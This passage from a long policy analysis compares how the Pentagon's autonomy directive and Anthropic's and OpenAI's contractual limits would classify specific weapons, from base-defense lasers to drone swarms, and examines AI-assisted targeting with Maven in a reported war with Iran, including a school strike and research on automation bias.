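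Human Rights Watch had better grounds for its broader worry that the memo's priorities conflict with the requirement. Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles, and asked for the newest models within 30 days of their public release. A weapon built around a frontier model could hardly get new versions that quickly and still go through the Directive's tests and repeat reviews.

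Two of Hegseth's orders might loosen the Directive without repealing it. He ordered the Pentagon's chief AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. He also told Michael's office to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The Directive's requirement of human judgment is not in a statute, so the memo may let the board waive it. Hegseth did not explain how this power relates to the deputy secretary's power to waive the senior review. There is no public sign that the board has used its power on the Directive.

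### The weapons the Pentagon is building

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he wants the command to have some of the powers of a military service and to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Two weeks later, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each existing service will also set up its own component of the command.

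The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to get it working. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the team's leaders, in a memo of 30 November, set a deadline of 7 January for sending Trump a nominee for commander. The leaders plan to ask Congress for the legal powers they need, and wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

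The command's name does not prove that the Pentagon's disclaimers were false, because an unmanned weapon does not have to select its own targets. A soldier who flies an explosive drone into a truck while watching through its camera, for example, has chosen the target himself. The leaders of Project Agincourt described the command's mission as building cheap "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers, and the published wording does not mention weapons that choose what to attack. The command will probably buy some weapons that soldiers direct and some that select their own targets.

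The budget is similarly ambiguous. Senator Joni Ernst said at the May hearing that the Pentagon wanted to raise funding for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. Michael said the group would coordinate drones, defenses against drones and other equipment for the next war. The increase shows how much the Pentagon values uncrewed systems, but not how many of them will attack without a person's approval.

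Michael's statements about his plans are stronger evidence. He told the May hearing that the Directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries might build, and the White House ordered an update in June. He wanted machines that find and destroy naval mines by themselves, and he described Golden Dome's interceptors as having "an autonomous element". He also told Kelly that Google's models might be better than others "from an autonomous weapons standpoint", because the company has so much video from YouTube and home cameras. So at least one senior official was considering commercial AI for autonomous weapons less than three months after Parnell said the Pentagon did not want such weapons to operate without human involvement.

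Pirate Wires reported in March that Michael "certainly does not deny" wanting autonomous weapons, and he said on the podcast that he needed a supplier who would work with him on autonomy because "someday it'll be real". He expected the degree of autonomy to depend on the risk, with more in space than in a town. An interceptor that picks out a missile and destroys it before anyone can react fits Parnell's disclaimer only if the decision to switch the system on counts as "human involvement".

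## How the three wordings treat particular weapons

The three wordings differ most on defensive weapons that choose their own targets under human supervision. The Directive classes these weapons as autonomous but often exempts them from senior review. Anthropic's limit probably allows them. OpenAI's headline promise rules them out, but the sentence in its contract probably doesn't. The wordings are clearer on munitions that find and attack targets over enemy territory without supervision. Both companies' public statements exclude these, while the Directive allows them after review.

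Testing the wordings on real weapons requires the artificial assumption that Claude or an OpenAI model selects the weapon's targets. There is no public evidence that either company's model does this in the American systems discussed here (the LOCUST laser, the planned space-based interceptors and the Altius drone). The Harpy is Israeli and the V2U is Russian, so this section considers how the Pentagon would have to treat those weapons if the U.S. military had them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) contains the Pentagon's rules in force during the dispute.

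### A laser that defends a base

LOCUST is an anti-drone laser made by the Virginia company AeroVironment. *Demystifying Directed Energy Starts at the Trigger* (Westman 2026), by one of the company's directors, describes a person firing it with an Xbox controller while algorithms guide the aim until it locks onto the drone. Hegseth shot down a drone this way at a test range after a brief introduction. The person at the controller selects the target, so the laser is semi-autonomous when crews use it like this.

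AeroVironment advertises the newest version, the X3, as having "AI-enabled detection, tracking and engagement automation", according to Breaking Defense's *AV unveils LOCUST X3, latest entrant into laser counter-drone race* (2026). That phrase does not make clear whether a person must approve each shot. The Army has since awarded the company $464.8 million for the X3, as Task & Purpose's *Army to spend $465 million on ‘Group 3 killer’ anti-drone laser* (2026) reported.

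In Michael's scenario, hundreds of drones attack a base at night while the soldiers sleep. If the operator on duty switches the laser to automatic and a model selects the order in which to burn the drones, the laser becomes an autonomous weapon. It still doesn't need the senior review, because it meets the conditions for defending a base: the targets are equipment, the attack is a mass attack, there are people on the base, and an operator is watching and can stop the laser. If the military plans to run the laser with nobody watching, senior officials must approve it.

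The word "equipment" is a looser safeguard than it sounds, because it also covers a helicopter with a crew aboard. An exempt laser still needs the ordinary approvals. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a Hegseth memo meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

Read literally, Anthropic's limit allows the supervised laser, since the operator is not out of the loop entirely. The company seems to have read the limit that way when it entered the Pentagon's $100 million contest for voice-controlled drone swarms during the dispute. A person familiar with the bid said Anthropic saw no breach of its red line because a human could monitor the swarm and stop it, according to ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026), a Bloomberg report.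 But the same person said Claude would make no targeting decisions in the swarm, whereas in this exercise it chooses which drones to shoot, so the bid is only moderate evidence of how Anthropic would apply its limit to the laser.

The laser fits Amodei's definition of a fully autonomous weapon when nobody is watching it. Anthropic might still have allowed Claude to run it, as the company granted an exception for this scenario, according to Michael's account to Pirate Wires (2026).

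If "autonomous weapons systems" has the Directive's meaning, OpenAI's headline promise bars its model from directing the laser, with or without a supervising operator. The contract sentence probably doesn't bar either use, because it applies only where a rule requires human control, and the Pentagon can use the laser without a supervisor if senior officials approve.

### An interceptor in orbit

The interceptors planned for Golden Dome exist only as prototypes. Space Systems Command, which is buying them for the Space Force, wants a constellation in low orbit that can hit missiles while they climb, coast through space or glide toward their targets, and it wants a demonstration by 2028. In August 2026 the competing companies passed the first of four tests, which covered designs and components, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test;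 Homeland System Needs AI* (2026). The companies must still show that an interceptor works in space and that it works with the rest of Golden Dome before the Pentagon decides on production.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, wants operators to be able to set the automation anywhere "from none to fully automated", and expects them to increase it as a fight gets faster. Whether a person or the system selects the target therefore depends on the setting and on when a person makes the decision.

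Suppose satellites detect five missiles rising from a launch site. An officer who marks those five for destruction has selected a discrete group, much like a particular flight of enemy aircraft. The system is still semi-autonomous if software then tells the warheads from the decoys, assigns the interceptors and times the shots. The officer may be able to make that one decision in ninety seconds. But if the officer had switched the shield on an hour earlier and set it to hit anything launched from that country, there would have been no missiles to select yet. The system would then select every target itself, which makes it autonomous.

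A system with both settings needs the senior review unless an exemption applies, and probably none does. The exemption for bases allows the weapon to be some distance from what it protects, but it covers only the local defense of installations with people in them. In the first 90 seconds, nobody may know whether a missile is heading for an air base, a city or the sea. Pentagon lawyers could argue that "installation" covers the whole country, but then "local" would mean nothing. They would have a better case for exempting interceptors assigned to protect particular bases.

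Amodei's public definition makes no exception for missile defense, but the contract Anthropic offered apparently did. An Anthropic spokesman told Semafor that every version the company proposed would have let its models support "missile defense and similar uses". That support might mean only tracking missiles, but Amodei reportedly repeated in his meeting with Hegseth that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defense. That sounds more like letting Claude choose what to hit.

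People familiar with Anthropic's view described this offer to Semafor as an exception for "otherwise prohibited weapons". That is some evidence against the literal reading of the limit, under which Anthropic would allow any weapon that a person could stop. An interceptor with an officer at the abort switch would then need no exception. But Anthropic's existing contract restricted far more than fully autonomous weapons, and the exception may have been to those broader terms.

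OpenAI's promise bars the fully automated setting of a missile-defense system. The contract sentence probably doesn't, because there is no obvious rule requiring a person to control the interception of a missile. The 2022 policy on nuclear weapons covers American decisions to use them, not decisions to shoot down another country's.

OpenAI's refusal to deploy models on devices gives less protection here than usual. Guetlein said Golden Dome uses AI mainly to combine data from a wide range of sensors, and that the system must then pick the best weapon for each threat. Computers on the ground could do both jobs, so an OpenAI model in a data center could select the missiles without running on any satellite, if it could answer fast enough.

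### Radar hunters and the V2U

Israel's Harpy, a drone dating from the early 1990s, finds enemy radars by their signals and destroys them. In the example Horowitz gave Schneider, a pilot fires a semi-autonomous missile at one particular radar. When a crew sends a Harpy to circle over a region until an enemy radar switches on, the crew chooses only a class of target, and the Harpy chooses the radar. Just Security calls the Harpy arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, but "arguably" seems too cautious when the drone is used this way.

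The same Harpy could also count as semi-autonomous. It would fit the Directive's rule for homing munitions that lock on after launch if the crew knew of one radar and made the search area so small that the seeker was unlikely to find another.

Russia deployed the V2U, a newer loitering munition, in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence later called it autonomous. It can operate where jamming blocks radio contact, and it reportedly uses AI to recognize, select and attack targets without an operator. These claims come from Ukraine, which Russia is attacking, so they deserve some caution. If they are right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon because it selects its own targets.

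If the US military had these weapons, both would need the senior review. Neither fits an exemption, because both attack rather than defend and destroy things rather than jam them. The reviewers might still judge the risk to bystanders differently, because a seeker that detects military radar has a much narrower job than software that must recognize whatever passes in front of its sensors. A drone without a radio link also can't get more input from an operator when it reaches the limits of its intended time or area, so it would have to stop.

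Anthropic's limit bars Claude from selecting targets for either weapon if no operator stays connected to stop it, but the company's argument about reliability is stronger for the V2U.

OpenAI's promise also bars both weapons. The contract sentence would probably not bar either one once senior officials had approved it, but the cloud restriction would keep OpenAI's model out of any munition that searches for targets without a radio link.

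### A drone that waits for approval

Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones, which run on the company's Lattice software, can recognize and track targets by themselves and coordinate with one another to hunt and strike them. Anduril has marketed them with an "operator on the loop". But according to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that once an Altius has found a possible target, the operator must decide whether to attack. A person is therefore in the loop as the company runs the system.

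Suppose a model identifies a truck in video from an Altius drone and prompts the operator to approve a strike. Under the Directive, the drone is semi-autonomous, because the model has drawn the operator's attention to a potential target and the operator selects it by approving. It would still be semi-autonomous if the radio link then failed and the drone finished the attack alone. Transformer reports that the Bumblebee drones Ukraine uses work this way, with a person selecting the target and the drone able to do the rest, including the final strike.

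An Altius can skip the senior review only if the Pentagon doesn't intend it to have an autonomous mode. The Directive says Pentagon purchasing rules must require officials to document that a weapon qualifies for an exemption, and that they should do so before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders need specific approval to later use or modify the weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption. An officer who turned off the step for approving strikes on their own authority would therefore break the Directive, even without changing the hardware.

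Anthropic's limit allows Claude to work in an Altius whose operator approves each strike, because Amodei accepts partially autonomous weapons and here a person decides to attack. OpenAI's contract sentence allows it too, since the model isn't directing the drone "independently". The headline promise probably allows it as well. This is slightly uncertain because the Directive's definition depends on what a weapon "can" do, and an Altius can apparently attack without the operator's approval.

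If a unit switched off the approval step without permission, OpenAI's contract sentence might apply to a conventional weapon, which it usually wouldn't. Pentagon policy would require an operator to keep control of target selection, and the model would be directing an autonomous weapon without that control. The Pentagon could lift the contract's restriction by approving the drone for autonomous use.

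### A swarm sent after tanks that scatter

In Just Security's example, a brigade launches its drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The swarm is semi-autonomous at launch because a person has selected a specific target group. But a tank moving at 30 kilometers an hour covers 10 kilometers in 20 minutes, so tanks that scattered as soon as they were spotted could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometers.

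The Directive's examples of a target group all contain the word "particular", and Just Security infers from this that "any armored vehicle" or "any hostile soldier" would be too broad. It is still unclear how narrowly a group must be defined.

A sensible test is whether the drones still have information that identifies the original tanks. If a reconnaissance aircraft has followed each tank and keeps sending the tanks' positions to the drones, they are attacking the group that the officer chose, however far apart the tanks now are. If the drones have only a picture of the tank model and a boundary on a map, they are looking for a type of target, because they can't distinguish the original tanks from any others of that model inside the boundary.

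A boundary could be enough if good intelligence showed no other tanks inside it. The Directive's rule for homing munitions supports this, since it also relies on keeping other targets out of the seeker's view. Keeping them out is much easier in one valley than across 300 square kilometers.

The Directive gives more guidance on how the swarm should behave than on how to classify it. Its rule about stopping or getting more input also covers semi-autonomous weapons. If the officer meant to hit a column on a road and the column has gone, the drones should get more input before they start searching. If their designers intend them to search without it, the search is an intended autonomous mode, and the swarm needed the senior review before it reached the brigade.

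Before the tanks scatter, Anthropic's limit probably allows Claude to assign drones to them, because a person chose the formation. After they scatter, it is unclear whether the limit still allows this, because the software picks out each tank and Amodei's definition doesn't specify whether the officer's earlier choice is enough. If an operator can still call the drones off, the literal reading of the limit allows the search anyway. If jamming has cut the link and the drones search for targets by description, Claude is selecting targets for a fully autonomous weapon.

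It is also unclear whether OpenAI's promise applies after the tanks scatter, because that depends on whether the swarm has become autonomous. The contract sentence might apply if the Pentagon had approved the swarm only for targets that an operator selects. It probably wouldn't if senior officials had approved the drones to find and attack targets by themselves.

Neither company offered to select targets in the drone contest. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) asked for software that would turn a commander's spoken, written or touch commands into machine actions. According to ThePrint, later stages of the contest cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and then "launch to termination", so it could lead to software that selects targets. Anthropic proposed having Claude coordinate the fleet, but the Pentagon didn't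 choose its bid. Two bids that listed OpenAI as a partner won places, and its technology was confined to translating commands.

### Capability or manner of use

Most of these weapons can change category without a change in hardware. The laser changes category when its operator switches it from manual control to automatic, and the Harpy does when its crew widens the search area. Just Security concludes that whether a weapon is autonomous depends on both its technical capacity and the choice to let it act alone.

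The Directive's review requirement depends on choices the Pentagon makes in advance. An interceptor with an intended automatic setting needs the senior review even if no operator ever uses that setting. An Altius that could attack without an operator doesn't need the review if the Pentagon never intends it to attack that way. Anthropic's limit depends much more on what happens in the field. Using Claude in an Altius could comply with the limit one day and breach it the next if a unit stopped using an operator.

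Outsiders have trouble checking how a military uses a weapon. The Turkish company STM says that a human operator fully performs its Kargu-2 drone's precision strikes. But a 2021 UN report described the drone's use in Libya against convoys and retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, which STM disputes. A company that supplies only the AI model would know even less about what happened.

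### Missiles and people

An incoming missile is a better target for an autonomous weapon than a person. It moves like almost nothing else in the sky, it is a threat regardless of what anyone on the ground intends, and there may be no time to ask for human approval. Whether the military may attack a person can depend on what that person is doing. A soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands is no longer a lawful target, and software has to detect that surrender from a moving drone.

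Testing is also harder for attacks on people. Transformer compares autonomous weapons with Waymo's driverless cars, which needed years of driving data and supervised testing before they worked even in carefully mapped places. It argues that general-purpose models would need similarly extensive training on battlefield data, and that nobody can yet predict where they would fail. One of its examples is a drone that occasionally fails to recognize children.

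The distinction has limits. A rocket carrying a civilian satellite also climbs fast from a launch pad, so an interceptor with 90 seconds to act would have to distinguish it from a missile. Over a busy base, the laser might have to distinguish drones from friendly helicopters.

The Directive makes this distinction in its exemptions, none of which covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets. Anthropic apparently made it in the contract it offered but left it out of its public definition. Neither OpenAI's promise nor its contract sentence includes it, so the promise as written treats a laser that shoots down drones the same as a drone that hunts people.

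### The classifications compared

The table assumes that the company's model picks the targets, or proposes them where an operator approves each strike. It excludes OpenAI's cloud restriction, which would keep OpenAI's model out of the Harpy and the V2U anyway.

| Weapon and how the military uses it | Who selects the target | Directive | Anthropic's limit | OpenAI's headline promise | OpenAI's contract sentence |
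|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base laser on automatic, operator watching | The software | Autonomous; no senior review | Uncertain, probably allowed | Barred | Uncertain, probably allowed |
| Base laser on automatic, nobody watching | The software | Autonomous; senior review | Uncertain: the definition bars it, but Anthropic reportedly granted an exception | Barred | Uncertain, probably allowed once approved |
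| Space-based interceptor, fully automated | The software | Autonomous; senior review probable but uncertain | Uncertain, probably allowed under the contract Anthropic offered | Barred | Uncertain, probably allowed |
| Harpy searching a region for any enemy radar | The munition | Autonomous; senior review | Barred if nobody can stop it | Barred | Uncertain, probably allowed once approved |
| V2U, if reports are right | The munition | Autonomous; senior review | Barred | Barred | Uncertain, probably allowed once approved |
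| Altius, operator approves each strike | The operator | Semi-autonomous; no senior review unless the Pentagon intends an autonomous mode | Allowed | Uncertain, probably allowed | Allowed |
| Swarm, tank formation intact | The officer who chose the formation | Semi-autonomous; no senior review unless the Pentagon intends an autonomous mode | Uncertain, probably allowed | Uncertain, probably allowed | Allowed |
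| Swarm, tanks scattered | Uncertain: the officer if something still ties the search to those tanks, otherwise the software | Uncertain; senior review if designers intend the drones to search alone | Uncertain; barred if the drones hunt by description and nobody can stop them | Uncertain; barred if the swarm has become autonomous | Uncertain; perhaps barred if the Pentagon approved only operator-selected targets |

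## Whether software that picks targets counts as a weapon

All three wordings allow software to choose what to bomb if a person approves each choice, as the operator of an Altius drone does. The Pentagon relied heavily on targeting software in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the day after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. On the first day, missiles that were almost certainly American hit a school.

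### How Maven fits into a strike

The main targeting software in the war was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of a project the Pentagon launched in 2017. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* quotes Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, comparing the display to "Google Earth for war". White dots on a map mark places and objects, each with coordinates, a description and a friend-or-foe label. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every American regional command was using Maven by March, when the deputy secretary of defense moved to give it a stable budget.

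Suppose a satellite photographs a row of trucks in the Iranian desert. Image-recognition software marks them as possible missile launchers, and Maven displays the mark with radar data and intelligence reports. Maven may then suggest the trucks as a target, help staff decide how urgent they are, and compare the munitions and fuel a strike would take. A person approves the strike, and a pilot or a ship's crew carries it out. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes staff doing the planning by clicking and dragging in a single program, which it says cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

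According to Albergotti, Claude, a language model, quickly scanned and summarized relevant documents for Maven. Other accounts describe a larger role. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an Air Force officer, describes Claude as an additional "reasoning layer". The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Maven used Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them and match weapons to them. The Decoder described the largest role, repeating earlier reports that Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

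The strongest of these claims may attribute to Claude everything Maven did. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth in March what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the school, and the Pentagon has not answered publicly. Claude was not the only language model involved. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the administration acknowledged in a lawsuit that it had used Grok, from Elon Musk's company, to enable strikes on Iran. A statement in court is better evidence than an unnamed source, though "enable" could mean anything from summarizing reports to picking targets.

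Even a model that only summarizes can do harm. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) mentions a special operations analyst whose chatbot, which had no connection to any weapon, produced a false claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. American forces nearly boarded the ship.

Maven's image recognition identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to specialists cited in *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, an article republished by Argentina's defense university (UNDEF). Those figures probably come from tests done before the war, and the software may have improved since.

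### The first day of the war with Iran

Central Command, which ran the campaign, counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. The figure usually given for the first 24 hours is more than 1,000. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said publicly that processes that used to take hours or days took seconds with AI. This speed also protected American crews. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that warnings that once took 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit now took two or three seconds.

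On that first day, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though some other counts are higher. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, because it had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon had still not released its own findings in late November. According to Amnesty International USA, the Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a defense bill that would restrict Hegseth's travel funds until he releases them.

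The account of how the school became a target comes mostly from unnamed officials. The building once belonged to an Iranian naval base. By 2017, walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base. American databases still listed it as a military site, even though the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. Torpey, summarizing a Bloomberg investigation, writes that an analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

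Officials who had taken part in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that staff fed the site into Maven along with other candidates, and that Maven's output recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why. The officials named bad intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on Maven as failures. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had also shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site before the launch.

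Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was feasible, though it doesn't prove that the earlier software was defective, since Palantir may never have promised one.

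Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people instead. They thought the compound was a "deliberate" target, meaning that staff had listed it well in advance and military lawyers could examine it. Reviewers would normally have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti argued that AI might have prevented the disaster, because comparing old and new satellite images, or a simple web search, could have revealed the school.

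The two accounts agree that old data put the school on the list and that people failed to remove it. They differ on whether people failed partly because they trusted Maven to catch such errors. Albergotti wrote in March, six months before officials described the internal review to Bloomberg, so the later account deserves more weight on this point, although the review's report is unpublished.

Neither account shows that Claude had anything to do with choosing the school. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. But he said the strike had not violated Anthropic's policies, because its principle was that "a human makes the final decision" and he thought the military had obeyed it. The Next Web objected that he couldn't know this without knowing how the military had used Claude. That objection goes slightly too far, because Amodei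 could infer from the military's normal procedures that an officer had approved the strike. But Anthropic could not see the military's work, so he was relying on those procedures.

A rule against autonomous weapons would not have protected the school. If an officer approved the target, the strike complied with Anthropic's limit and the sentence in OpenAI's contract, whatever the software did beforehand. The missiles were probably Tomahawks, which fly to a location people have given them, so the Directive would not have treated them as autonomous either.

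### A definition that includes software

*Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes a definition of autonomous weapon systems that includes software. It would cover "any agent" that can select and engage targets without a human operator intervening after activation, whether the agent is built into a munition or is a program that commands munitions from elsewhere.

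The argument starts from the Directive's existing definition, which depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. In practice, people still apply it to the drone or the missile, but software increasingly combines sensor data, assigns targets and determines when to strike. If the Pentagon tests and reviews only the munitions, it may never examine the software that selects their targets.

In the earlier example, a model in a data center watches video from twenty drones and sends each one a target. An official who examined the drones one at a time would find that each flies where it is directed. Under the CSIS definition, the program in the data center would itself be a weapon, so OpenAI's argument that keeping its models on remote servers keeps them out of such weapons would fail.

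The proposed definition would probably not cover Maven as the military reportedly used it in Iran, because a person who approves a target has intervened. But according to the commentary in the same analysis, the change would bring in any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include Maven and much other software. The narrower reading is safer because lawyers would apply the definition, not the commentary.

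CSIS wants the Pentagon to own and build a common layer of software for directing drones, and to start experimenting with autonomy in exercises, because Russia is already learning from fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. A broader definition would make the military evaluate that software as it would a weapon, but CSIS is not trying to slow work on autonomous weapons.

The main argument for keeping the definition tied to the weapon is that a broader one would cover too much. If software counted as a weapon whenever it contributed to a strike, a weather forecast, a map or the database that still listed the school as a base might count too. The Directive's reviewers also check things like whether a weapon will stay within a set area and stop when it should, which makes little sense for a program that summarizes documents. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the air attacks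 of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Horowitz draws much the same distinction between decision support and weapons.

These are good reasons to reject the broad version, but they don't rule out the narrow one, which covers only software that controls an attack. Deptula draws the same line. A Just Security article, which favors tighter definitions over an overhaul, questions whether the current categories are precise enough for new platforms that use AI in new ways. Stating that a weapon system includes any software that selects its targets would fix much of the problem without classifying every database as a weapon.

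Maven could also cross that line. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. According to Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), the doctrine states that humans initiate actions under current rules but foresees systems in which AI initiates them under human control. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making American plans look alarming, so its summary warrants some caution. If it is accurate, an officer who now approves each target might one day only watch and intervene. Software that acted without that approval would meet the CSIS definition, even if its interface stayed the same.

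### What counts as enough human involvement

Counting the software as a weapon doesn't settle what the person using it has to do. Human Rights Watch campaigns for "meaningful human control", which requires more than having someone approve the result. Its 2020 report *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* divides the idea into three parts: people must understand the situation and the system and have time to deliberate, the technology must be predictable and reliable, and there must be limits on where and for how long it operates.

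Human Rights Watch argues that without such control, weapons would have difficulty telling civilians from fighters, partly because software misses subtle clues to people's intentions. The opacity of these systems would also make it hard to hold an operator or developer accountable, and biased algorithms could disproportionately harm people of color, women and people with disabilities. The organization is writing about weapons that attack on their own, but its points about opacity and bias apply just as well to a program that ranks targets for an officer, who would find it hard to reject a target without knowing why the program ranked it first.

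A military can use the phrase "meaningful human control" without adopting a strict standard. British defense doctrine also uses it, according to The Cove, an Australian Army site, but says that such control comes "through context-appropriate human involvement", which is hardly stricter than the American standard of appropriate human judgment. Human Rights Watch's list is more useful than the phrase because someone can check whether an officer had the time and information the list calls for.

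Even an officer with enough time and information may trust the software more than its reliability justifies. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it is why Horowitz worries about senior leaders. He told Schneider that tools like Maven may give commanders increasingly specific recommendations, and that the training, procedures and incentives that keep soldiers careful do not necessarily apply to senior leaders. Schneider recognized the habit from writing software with Claude. He kept approving its requests for permission to act, and eventually looked up how to turn them off.

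Experiments support the worry. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Half the students had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, they noticed it 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

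The missed events are the closer parallel to Minab. The students looked less carefully because they relied on the aid to alert them. Staff who expected Maven to flag stale records would have had the same reason to skip the check.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested how a robot's opinion affects decisions to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level of chance. They were volunteers who had seen each image only for a moment, so they had good reason to doubt their memory. A trained analyst who can consult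 a file should do better, but perhaps not when exhausted and facing a long queue.

In a larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that training can help, but that a short introduction might do more harm than good. It also fits Horowitz's concern about senior leaders, many of whom have probably seen little of AI beyond an impressive demonstration.

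### The time available for each target

The pace of the Iran campaign allows an estimate of how long a reviewer might have had for each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, or one every 86 seconds. If ten reviewers are always on duty, each target needs one of them, and they do nothing else, each reviewer has a little over 14 minutes per target. If two people must check every target independently, the time falls to about seven minutes.

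| Reviewers on duty | Time per target at the first day's pace | Time per target at the 38-day average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 3.5 hours |

The staffing figures are assumptions, and targets may not have been reviewed at the same rate as they were struck. According to Albergotti, analysts had compiled much of the target list over decades, and reviewers went through it again in the last day or two. Ten reviewers working around the clock for 48 hours would have had nearly half an hour for each of 1,000 targets. The calculation fits better for targets that nobody could list in advance, such as a missile launcher that has just left its shelter, because they have to be reviewed during the battle.

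Even so, people who know the system say there was too little time to review targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the windows for review were "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the opening assault had reduced the time for additional confirmations. Central Command's civilian-harm team had one remaining member, who would have had less than three minutes for each of the first day's targets even when working for 48 hours without sleep.

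More time helps only if the reviewer uses it to look at something new. Even a single reviewer on the first day in Iran would have had 17 times the five seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the law to guarantee. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster. He also wanted militaries to check the results of strikes, because otherwise they can't tell whether the software is making things better or worse.

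Two minutes with a satellite image from 2018 would have shown a reviewer the soccer pitch and playground markings at the school in Minab. But someone who spent all 14 minutes reading a summary based on the old database could have approved the strike in good faith.

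## Whether the limits hold when the rules change

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive within 90 days. A new version could change OpenAI's limit but not Anthropic's. Anthropic wrote its own definition of the weapons it won't supply, so only Anthropic can revise it. OpenAI's contract sentence applies where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon writes Department policy. OpenAI claims that its contract holds the Pentagon to the policies in force at signing, but the wording it has published doesn't do that.

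### OpenAI's claim that its contract fixes the rules

In its post about the deal, OpenAI wrote that the contract refers to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons "as they exist today", and that even if the government changes them, use of its models "must still remain aligned with the current standards reflected in the agreement". Someone then asked on X whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or at the time of use. Mulligan replied that OpenAI intended it to mean "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed".

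The published sentences on weapons contain only one date, 25 January 2023, which is in the last sentence, where the Directive is cited on testing. The sentence that permits "all lawful purposes" and the one about human control are undated. At most, then, the date fixes in place a duty to test AI in realistic conditions before deployment, but no rule about what people must do.

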